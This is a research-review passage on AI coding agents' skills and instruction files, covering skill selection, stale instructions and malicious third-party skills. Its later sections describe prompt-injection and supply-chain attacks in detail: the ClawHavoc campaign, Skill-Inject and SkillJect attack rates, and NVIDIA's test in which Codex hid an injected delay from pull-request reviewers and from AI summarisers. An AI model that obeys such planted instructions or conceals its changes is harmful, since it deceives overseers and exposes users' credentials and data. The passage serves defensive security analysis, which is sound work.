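More skills give the model more ways to choose badly, and when a task needs knowledge that a skill supplies, a bad choice shows up as a failed task. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, took tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with skills meant to help. They kept 38 combinations of task and model in which every such skill raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Compared with runs that had only the helpful skills, the pass rate was 8 points lower with a library of 52 skills, 14 points lower with 102 and 21 points lower with 202.

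Most of the fall at 202 skills came from skill selection. The share of runs that used only helpful skills dropped from 88.0% to 52.6%, and the share that used no skill rose from 12.0% to 38.5%. Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped using skills, while Sonnet 4.6 more often picked a wrong one. In a task to count coins in a Mario video, the agent chose a skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs, because that skill's description resembled the request more closely than the helpful skills' descriptions did.

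The 21-point figure needs some caution. It averages a fall of 26 points for Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Sonnet 4.6, and when Song and Wei allowed for differences between tasks, the interval for Sonnet ran from −11 to 41 points. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, treats the result as a case study under particular conditions, not as the typical effect of a large library. Choosing tasks by their measured gain is also risky, because some gains are luck. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, showed this with SkillsBench data. A rule for deciding when to use skills appeared to improve results by 2–3 points, but it appeared to improve them by 4–7 points after the researchers shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect. Luck may therefore have raised the starting point in the 202-skill study, but it would have done so equally for every library size,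 so it cannot explain why the loss grew from 8 to 21 points.

Other researchers disagree about where the decline begins. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested Claude Code and found most of the drop between one skill and ten, with little change from there up to 30. When the agent failed, it usually called no skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which models chose correctly 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The payments firm, with 40 skills, might see a clear effect or hardly any.

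According to *Dynamic Agent Skills*, grouping skills into a hierarchy or adding instructions that distinguish similar ones can delay the drop. A skill library can still be worth having. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), agents scored 56.8% on average with one and 45.0% without. But irrelevant skills still get in the way. *SkillCoach* (2026) tested agents with distracting skills alongside the right ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 98 to 78, although the model still followed the skills well. The paper expects overlapping skills to be normal in company repositories.

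An agent that has opened the right skill still has to follow its instructions along with everything else in its context. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between one and twenty simple instructions at once, such as a word limit, a required heading or a set format. With one instruction, the models complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%, and no error message appeared when a model dropped an instruction.

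Part of that decline was unavoidable because the researchers combined instructions at random, and some combinations were impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Other conflicts were less obvious. When GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format, it could no longer satisfy four of the other seven instructions, including one to write only in lowercase. Company instructions written by several people may contain similar conflicts, though the writers would presumably have noticed the most obvious ones.

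A model can follow each rule fairly reliably and still almost never follow all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that compliance with individual instructions held up much better than compliance with the whole set. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it follows all 80 in fewer than 2% of answers. In an experiment by Eliav, reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), five models produced almost no violation-free answers once they had 80 rules. In another experiment from the same review, by Mittal, models followed prohibitions almost as well when they had to do a second task at the same time. Prohibitions may therefore hold up better than format requirements, at least when the added load is a second task.

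### Is the average loss too small to matter?

Adding the similar skill lowered fidelity by 2.6 points, about a quarter of what the installed skill contributed. Replacing the installed skill entirely with the similar one lowered fidelity by only 11 points, because many requirements were unmet even with the installed skill alone (fidelity was 57.3%), and many were met without it.

The average also includes many runs in which nothing went wrong. In the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent no longer fulfilled 37% of the exclusive core functions that it had fulfilled with the installed skill alone, but only 8% of the shared ones. Fidelity also weights every requirement equally, so a missing heading lowers the score as much as a forbidden commit. Skills contain both kinds of rule, and the average does not show which kind the agent dropped.

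Suppose the payments firm makes 50 requests a week for jobs that two of its skills could do. At the rates Yan and colleagues measured, the agent would use the wrong skill in place of the right one about six times a week. Roughly once every four months, its final reply would name the skill it had used. A reviewer can add a required heading that is missing as a result, but if the missing item is the name of the person who approved a change to refunds, the firm may discover the gap only when an auditor asks for the record.

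Skills are an unreliable place for critical rules even without a conflict. In the same experiments, the agent did not use the installed skill in 30.3% of runs when it was the only one available. A rule whose breach would do serious harm therefore needs a built-in control or a hook where possible, whether or not another skill conflicts with it. Preventing conflicts is more worthwhile for conventions that no control can express.

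### A guard at the first read

Yan and colleagues found that the outcome of a conflict usually depends on which skill the agent opens first. In 79 combinations of skill pair and model, the agent opened different skills first in two nearly identical runs. When it started with the similar skill, its fulfilment of the core functions unique to the installed skill was 9.4 points lower. The gap was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5, but there was no gap for Opus 5, which often reads both skills. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it had not yet changed any files, so there was still time to redirect it.

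Their guard is the hook from the previous section, which redirects the model to the installed skill. It keeps blocking the similar skill after the agent starts using the installed one. The hook mentions none of the requirements, so any improvement has to come from the skill the model then reads.

The researchers tested the hook on the 187 combinations in which the model had previously opened the similar skill first, running each with and without it. Fidelity on exclusive core functions rose by 9.1 points over all runs, and by 17.8 points where the agent tried to open the similar skill first in both runs. Redirected runs did as well on average as runs that had opened the right skill unprompted, although the margin of error was about 10 points either way. Task completion did not change significantly.

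The hook cannot help when the agent opens neither skill, and those runs accounted for the largest part of the lost fidelity. Somebody also has to decide in advance which skill should take priority. Every request in the experiment was meant for the installed skill, but in a company some requests may call for the other one, and a fixed block would then keep the agent from using the right skill.

The easiest step for the payments firm is to delete the skills in the copied collection that duplicate its own, as Yan and colleagues recommend. The engineer wanted only the database migration skill. A guard suits cases where the firm has to keep both skills, for instance because the second comes in a plugin that people need for other reasons. If both skills contain rules worth keeping, merging them into one file preserves more than a block does. The firm then has to maintain that file itself, because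 later corrections to the original skills will not reach it.

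## Instructions that have gone out of date

A company that merges two skills or writes its own instruction files also has to keep those files correct. An instruction is stale when the code, policy or organisation it describes has changed but its text has not. Suppose the payments firm starts requiring a manager's approval for refunds above £200 instead of £500, but nobody updates the refund skill. The agent will keep preparing £300 refunds without asking for approval. A reviewer who looks only at recent changes will miss the problem because the file hasn't changed.

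Some instructions cannot become false. Xu and Wu give the example "Run the tests before you commit", a rule that the team may later drop but that no change to the code can make untrue. A description such as "We use print for progress messages" becomes false when the team switches to logging. Developers often phrase such descriptions as commands, so "Use print() for progress messages" looks just like a rule. The refund limit in the skill is also a description, since it repeats a policy that the firm keeps elsewhere.

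In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used language models to sort the statements in the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of popular GitHub repositories. On average, 52.6% were rules, 29.8% descriptions and 17.6% references such as commands and links. The share of statements that can go out of date is probably higher than 29.8%, because a description phrased as a command would presumably count as a rule. Zarzycki also found that 74% of directives give no reason, which makes it hard for later maintainers to judge whether those directives still apply.

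### How well teams maintain these files

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Xu and Wu cite, examined 441 private repositories at 27 companies. It found that teams never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after the first commit. Only 217 of the repositories contained any such files, which included tool settings and agent definitions as well as instructions. The researchers followed the files for only about 14 months, so many were still new.

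Figures from public repositories are lower. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit, though the files' median age was only about four months. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that 50% of 155 AGENTS.md files had never been changed. In Zarzycki's popular repositories, only 18% of instruction sets were unedited. Project inactivity does not seem to explain the unedited files, since *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 24 AGENTS.md files with a single commit, and all 24 projects had kept changing their code.

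A file that has not been edited recently may still be correct. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) compared the number of commits since a file's last update with the share of its references that were broken, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.03 at repository level). Checking a file's contents is therefore better than relying on the date of its last edit.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked instruction files for stale names using an existing program for checking README files. The program extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from an instruction file, then searches for each name in the current code and in the version from the file's first commit. A name that appears only in the older version counts as stale. The program found at least one stale name in 82 of 356 public repositories, which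 is the 23.0% that Xu and Wu cite.

The 23.0% figure makes the problem look larger than it is in any one file. The program flagged only 230 of the 18,048 references (1.27%) as stale, and the median affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The program also misses anything developers added after the first commit. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

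A larger study suggests that developers maintain file paths fairly well. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of open-source projects, and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of the wrong mentions had been wrong from the start. The study also followed 44,732 initially correct mentions for a median of 1.7 months, during which 2.6% went stale. Developers fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, so a developer who does not fix a path immediately is unlikely to fix it soon.

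A search for missing names cannot detect an outdated convention. If a team has moved from `print` to logging, an instruction file that still recommends `print` will pass the check, because `print` is still a valid Python function. The search would also miss an outdated refund limit. It is therefore much less certain how often conventions and policies go out of date than how often paths do.

Instructions go out of date in well-run projects too. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but for another 13 days a skill in its repository gave the dashboard's version as React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns. An agent that followed the skill during that time could have written outdated code. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex CLI repository instructed agents to update a document that no longer existed.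 The maintainers corrected both files, according to Xu and Wu.

### What agents do with a stale file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to test this. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests and a request for a new feature. The code consistently used one set of conventions, and the instruction file specified another. Adding the feature required choosing between the two sets four or five times, for instance on how to store amounts of money. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the file specified one option in some projects and the opposite in others, so a model's own preferences could not explain the overall result.

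Claude Code and Codex CLI attempted every project twice with the stale file alone and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs. With the stale file alone, 649 of 720 choices (the 90.1% given earlier) followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code's main exceptions were money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

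Claude Code named the conflict between the file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, so it had not simply overlooked the code. Yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. A developer who reads the reply closely can correct the result, but only after the agent has written the code.

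Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project the agent replaced a data type with plain text constants, as AGENTS.md specified, and the tests could no longer import the type.

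An earlier experiment had a similar result. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard that contradicted the working code. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in 39 trials, even when it prescribed worse practice, such as dividing sums of money with floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors.

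Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. As their explanation predicts, agents followed a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and a competing instruction reversed the outcome. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment never changed the channel through which the file or the code arrived, for instance by putting the code in the user's message. A model that follows any explicit sentence about such conflicts would have behaved the same way.

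### One sentence that favours the code

Besides giving existing code precedence over documentation, the added sentence tells the agent to report each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Measure | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that follow the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
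| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that pass the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

This is a large effect for very little work, and nobody has to find the stale lines first. The team can also use the reports as a list of lines to correct. Xu and Wu suggest that vendors put the same rule in their system prompts.

The projects were small, though, and the code in each was completely consistent, whereas a large company repository often contains several conventions at once. The agents also worked unsupervised on a single feature. Most importantly, the instruction file was always the outdated source, and the conflicts were about coding conventions, not security rules.

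Code sometimes breaks a rule because the team wrote the rule to change that code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Several of these rules described a migration. One banned imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The number of MUI imports fell from 132 when the team wrote the rule to 74 at the end of the study. An agent told to follow the existing code might add new ones.

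The same applies to security. If the payments firm forbids writing card numbers to logs but an old module does so, the agent should follow the policy. The firm could limit the sentence to style and structure, and state that security rules and planned migrations still apply, but it would have to test that wording. For migrations, Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which would also help an agent recognise that it should not copy the old code.

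The sentence can help with the refund limit only if the correct limit appears somewhere in the code. If the correct limit is only in a policy document that the agent never opens, the model has no conflict to report.

### Would it be simpler to delete the files?

Mohammadi and colleagues argue for deleting a convention file once it is out of date. In their tests, agents chose the better of two coding practices in 100% of decisions when they had a correct standard, in 33% when they had no standard and only the code as a guide, and in none when the standard was stale. Deleting the stale file therefore helped, but correcting it helped much more.

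Deleting instruction files looks more attractive if they do little to help the agent succeed. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. These files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Model-generated files slightly lowered the success rate on the same tasks, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%.

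The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files sooner. These were older models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may need overviews even less.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code solved 55.6% of tasks with an instruction file and 53.3% without, while Codex solved 56.9% with one and 58.8% without. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. Khatri's examination of failed runs is more informative. The agents mostly failed because they implemented the feature badly, and no fact in the instruction file would have prevented that.

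A warning about slow tests did seem to save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often, and its average time per task fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The drop may be chance, since it covers only five tasks, but fewer full test runs could plausibly explain it. Khatri also cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text that agents produced.

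These studies count a task as solved when the tests pass, so they leave out much of what companies write the files for. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at code quality in open-source projects that had started using agents. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects with no AI configuration files and by 27% in projects that had some. The files may not be the reason for the smaller rise, because careful teams are more likely to write them, and fewer than 4% of the projects with files had committed one before the month in which they adopted agents.

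Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only instructions that the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the repository. The payments firm should therefore delete the folder overview and any convention that the code already follows consistently, but keep its security rules, the warning about slow tests and notes on any planned migration. Where the code mixes several conventions, a written standard is still worth maintaining, because agents did much better with a correct standard than with code alone. The refund skill could tell the agent to look up the approval limit in the current policy, so that the firm only has to update the limit in one place.

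## Malicious third-party skills

An attacker can publish a skill designed to make other people's agents act against their interests. A company that installs it gives its agent the attacker's instructions alongside its own. Nobody at the payments firm has read 23 of the 24 skills that came from the public collection and the plugin, so nobody there would know if one of those 23 was malicious.

### Malicious, vulnerable and risky by design

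Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, call a skill malicious if it does at least one of six harmful things and its construction points to deliberate abuse, not a bug. The six are stealing credentials (passwords, keys and tokens), sending data to outsiders, downloading and running outside code, taking more privileges than the skill's stated job needs, manipulating the agent into bypassing safety controls, and containing functions that the skill's description leaves out. One email skill they found instructed the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address without asking the user for permission or mentioning it.

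A vulnerable skill has a weakness that others could exploit, although its author meant no harm. For instance, the author may have left a private key in the file or told the agent to print passwords in its output, where they can end up in a log. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Snyk found keys or passwords written into 34 skills on one registry, ClawHub. Some skill authors had apparently leaked their own by accident.

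Other skills are inherently risky because they fetch outside content, such as web pages, forum posts or files on another company's server. Even if the skill's author is honest and the code is sound, an attacker who can write to the outside source can place a prompt injection there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A skill that summarises customer reviews cannot avoid this risk, so the company has to decide whether the skill is useful enough to justify it.

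A company should remove a malicious skill and find out what it did, repair a vulnerable one, and limit what the agent may do while it uses one that fetches outside content. But it is often hard to tell from the code which of these a skill is. A script that reads a key from the developer's machine may need it to log in to a legitimate service, or may send it to an attacker.

### Why a skill is more dangerous than a web page

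Text on a web page reaches the model as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority than instructions. Several defences against prompt injection build on this by looking for instructions in places that should contain only data. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences do not help with skills. A skill file consists of instructions, so finding one there is not evidence of an attack, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is harmful.

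One example is a skill for making presentations, with an added instruction to back up every edited file to a "central server". An agent that follows this instruction is doing its job if the company runs the server, but is sending company documents to an attacker if the attacker runs it. The wording is the same in both cases, so the model can tell them apart only if its input also includes information about which servers the company has approved.

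A malicious skill can also use any access the agent already has. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, notes that such a skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. The payments firm's ticketing system would therefore receive the attacker's requests from a familiar account.

A person who installs a skill may think they are approving something much narrower than what it actually does. Li and colleagues report that security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this in December 2025 with a skill presented as a tool for converting images to GIFs. Its script returned normal output to the agent while downloading and running ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The model received only the normal output, which gave no sign that anything was wrong.

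All the malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection, which can lead the agent to accept code it would otherwise reject. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the skills they confirmed as malicious. They found 84.2% of these elements in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in program code, so a security team that checks only the scripts would miss most of them.

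### ClawHavoc, step by step

The best-documented campaign took place on ClawHub, the main registry for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw. In early 2026 the security vendor Koi audited all 2,857 skills there. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers began by publishing skills in bulk, which took almost no effort. According to Li and colleagues, ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and did not verify publishers' identities. Analysts at another security company, Antiy, later linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

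The attackers then exploited users' existing trust in other tools and services. Koi counted 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, so a user who mistyped the tool's name could install malware. Others posed as YouTube summarisers, cryptocurrency wallet trackers, automatic updaters or links to Gmail and Google Drive. According to Li and colleagues, the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

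A user who installed one of these skills found professional-looking documentation that listed another program as a prerequisite. The documentation directed Windows users to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside, and Mac users to a web page with a script to paste into the terminal. That script fetched a second script, which fetched the malware. The skill's folder therefore contained only a link and plausible instructions, with no malware for a reviewer to find.

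The attack could succeed whether the agent or the user followed those instructions. A model that refuses to run an unknown program offers little protection if the user then runs it to get the skill working.

On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, documents and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Koi also found two skills outside the main campaign that instead hid the attack in the middle of working code. The code searched a betting market, but one line gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed that line.

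Most of the ClawHavoc skills seem to have been aimed at individuals, particularly cryptocurrency traders, but skills reach companies through similar channels. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes three such channels at Transurban, a toll-road operator that took part in the study. Engineers find skills in public registries, receive them with open-source repositories they copy, or take them from colleagues' repositories. The skills rarely go through code review or the other checks the company applies to its software libraries.

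### How many skills are malicious?

Published figures range from 0.16% to more than a third, mainly because researchers counted different things in different places.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) | 42,447 from two registries | At least one potentially dangerous pattern | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | 3,984 from ClawHub | At least one flagged issue | 1,467 (36.82%) |
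| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | The same 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi (vendor) | 2,857 from ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two other registries | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it | 157 (0.16%) |

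The two largest percentages mostly count skills that are risky rather than malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* puts the true share of skills with a dangerous pattern at 23–30%, but only 5.2% of skills had severe signs that suggested malicious intent. It attributes most of the rest to careless development. The 36.82% also includes skills that merely fetch outside content or have access to money. A skill that issues refunds for the payments firm would be flagged for its access to money, however well written it was.

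The two counts of malicious skills on ClawHub, made at about the same time, can be reconciled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted 76, but this is a minimum because they did not have time to review every skill that their scanner flagged. Koi counted 341, which lies between that minimum and the 534 skills that the scanner rated critical.

Later counts for ClawHub agree less well. Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, but Koi reported only 824 on 16 February, when the registry held over 10,700 skills. *SkillGate* (2026) repeats the figure of 1,184 and equates it to roughly 20% of listed skills, while Koi's update works out at about 8%. Bitdefender, a security vendor, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. The analysts may have differed on whether to count skills that ClawHub had already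 removed. All of these counts come from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial interest in the threat, although Koi published the names of its original 341 skills for others to check.

Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate, partly because the two registries they searched, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mainly index skills that developers have put in public GitHub repositories, often for their own use. They also required stronger proof. A search for suspicious patterns reduced the 98,380 skills to 4,287, which the researchers ran in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 cases, such as a skill sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers then examined each case independently and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged that it probably or definitely was.

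Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so this method misses attacks that trigger later. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed skills, they found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the run. The paper does not report how many of those triggers were harmful. If all of them were, about 4% of skills in these registries would be malicious, not 0.16%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, or higher if the initial search missed some attacks.

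One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand and included an assurance that users' credentials would never be transmitted, but installed a script from the attacker's server. Another of the 157 copies a legitimate presentation skill and adds three lines that upload the user's files as a "backup". It closely resembles the example in *Skill-Inject*, so it may be a copy of a research demonstration, but it would still harm anyone who installed it. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

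The risk therefore depends heavily on the registry. Someone who picked 24 skills at random from the registries that Liu and colleagues searched would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one of the confirmed malicious skills. On ClawHub at the time of Koi's first audit, the chance would have been about 95%. In practice, people don't pick skills at random, and attackers try to make theirs easy to find.

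Choosing popular skills seems to help, but not reliably. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on the skills.sh registry. Li and colleagues report that, about five months later, a malicious skill on the same registry reached more than 1.7 million installations.

### How often agents obey a malicious skill

A malicious skill can cause harm through an agent only if the model selects the skill and follows its harmful instructions. Schmotz and colleagues tested whether agents follow such instructions by adding them to 23 skills and giving agents ordinary tasks that required those skills. Some of the instructions were obviously harmful, such as deleting the whole file system. Others, like the backup line, could be legitimate or harmful depending on the company's rules.

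In single runs, agents carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the obviously harmful instructions. The next lowest rates after Haiku were 15.9% for Opus 4.5 and 18.3% for GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex both reached 42.7%. More capable models were not always safer, since Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 46.3%, over five times that of the smaller Haiku.

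Agents followed the ambiguous instructions more often, in 41–79% of runs. An agent that sends a backup to the stated server has arguably done nothing wrong if no policy prohibits it, so the researchers also tested a system prompt that prohibited the action. This lowered the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. A written policy therefore helps, but an agent may still break it in about a quarter of runs. The payments firm could also use the harness's network sandbox to block uploads to unapproved addresses.

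Where the attacker puts the instruction also affects how often agents follow it. Agents carried out obviously harmful actions more often when those actions were in a separate script (62.8%) than in the skill's text (53.7%), in many cases because the model ran the script without reading it. In another test, adding a sentence to the skill's description raised the average rate from 38.7% to 52.8%. Reviewers should therefore read the description as carefully as the body.

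These attacks were simple, and a determined attacker would test and improve them. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automated that process and tried the resulting attacks on 100 skills from ClawHub. Claude Code never carried out malicious commands written directly into the skill file, with any of the models, but the automated attacks worked much more often.

| Model in Claude Code | Skills tested | Attacks in which the agent ran the hidden script |
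|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 97.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 30 | 95.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 | 92.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30 | 90.2% |
| MiMo-V2.7 | 30 | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28.7% |

The choice of model matters, as the two most resistant ones ran the script less than a third as often as DeepSeek-V4-flash or GLM-5.1. The two resistant models have since had successors, which may be more resistant. But even 29% is high for an attack that could empty an account. The attacker also doesn't need to know which model a company uses, since skills that Jia and colleagues developed against GLM-4.7 worked unchanged on Sonnet 4.6 in 35.8% of cases.

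Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent ran the script, whether or not the script could have done any damage. Sandboxing or asking the user for approval might have prevented the harm. They also tested malicious skills collected from public sources, and in most cases the agents refused or ignored the harmful instructions. The typical malicious skill in a registry is therefore probably less effective than the ones the researchers built, at least when it depends on persuading the model.

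Yang and colleagues found even higher rates in August 2026 with two agents that were available throughout Transurban. They used six language models to disguise 471 real shell commands as setup steps, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% with Qwen Code. These figures include runs in which the agent only said it would run the command, as well as runs in which it did, so they are not directly comparable to the ones in the table. The Qwen Code figure is also less certain, because the three models that judged its runs agreed no more often than expected by chance.

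The failed attacks in that study are not very reassuring, because the agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of all runs. Most of the other attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to run it. An agent that avoids harm this way does not warn the user, and the malicious skill stays installed.

Repeating an attack seems to help much more against some models than others. Schmotz and colleagues tried each obviously harmful instruction up to five times, varying the skill, position and task. The share that succeeded at least once was 16.7% for Opus 4.5, barely above its single-run rate of 15.9%, and 72.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex, up from 42.7%. The comparison is rough because the single runs covered more instructions, but it suggests that some models consistently refuse certain attacks. A company therefore can't reliably estimate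 its risk by applying these rates to each use of a skill as if the runs were independent. By that calculation, an attack that worked 16% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 30 runs.

### Hostile instruction files in repositories

An attacker can reach an agent without using a skill, through a repository's instruction files and settings. A repository can also depend on outside software libraries, which run their own code when somebody builds or tests the project.

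NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test that the company's security researchers ran on OpenAI's Codex. They built a small project that used a malicious library they had written, and a developer asked Codex to change a greeting in the program. During the task, a build step ran the library, which detected that it was inside Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the pull request description. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the automatic summary did not mention it.

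NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that it did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, because a library that can overwrite AGENTS.md can already run its own code. The library could have delayed the program without involving the agent.

However, the agent can turn a temporary compromise into a lasting one. If the payments firm found and removed the malicious library, the agent's changes would remain in the firm's own code, approved by a developer. A reviewer who relied on the summary would miss the delay, which is visible in the actual changes.

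Li and colleagues warn that a malicious skill can write into CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md and so influence later sessions. Deleting the skill does not remove the lines it added, so a company that finds one should also check the instruction files on every affected machine.

Two flaws in Claude Code allowed more direct attacks, because the attacker did not have to persuade the model. Check Point Research, part of a security vendor, disclosed both in February 2026. Li and colleagues describe the first, catalogued as CVE-2025-59536. A malicious repository could include a hook that ran shell commands as soon as Claude Code started there, before it asked the developer whether to trust the repository. A related setting could approve and start the attacker's MCP servers in the same way.

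The second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a repository's settings change the address where Claude Code sends its requests. The agent then sent its traffic to the attacker, including the tokens that identify the user's account, before the user saw any notice. An engineer at the payments firm could have leaked a token just by opening a stranger's repository in Claude Code.

Anthropic fixed the flaws in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65 respectively. Li and colleagues note that, of the seven incidents they studied, only these two came from a defect in one product rather than from the design of skills. A company can protect itself against both flaws by making sure no machine still runs an old version. No update can fully prevent a model from following a plausible but harmful instruction.

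### What organisations have lost

Public evidence is much better on how far malicious skills have spread than on what they have cost companies. Koi describes what the ClawHavoc malware was built to steal, but does not count victims or estimate losses. Li and colleagues describe the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, which the security company Zenity Labs reported. The campaign targeted cloud credentials, SSH keys and package-manager tokens on developers' machines and on the servers that build and test software. A thief could use these to enter a company's systems or publish malicious updates in its name, but Li and colleagues do not say how many companies this happened to.

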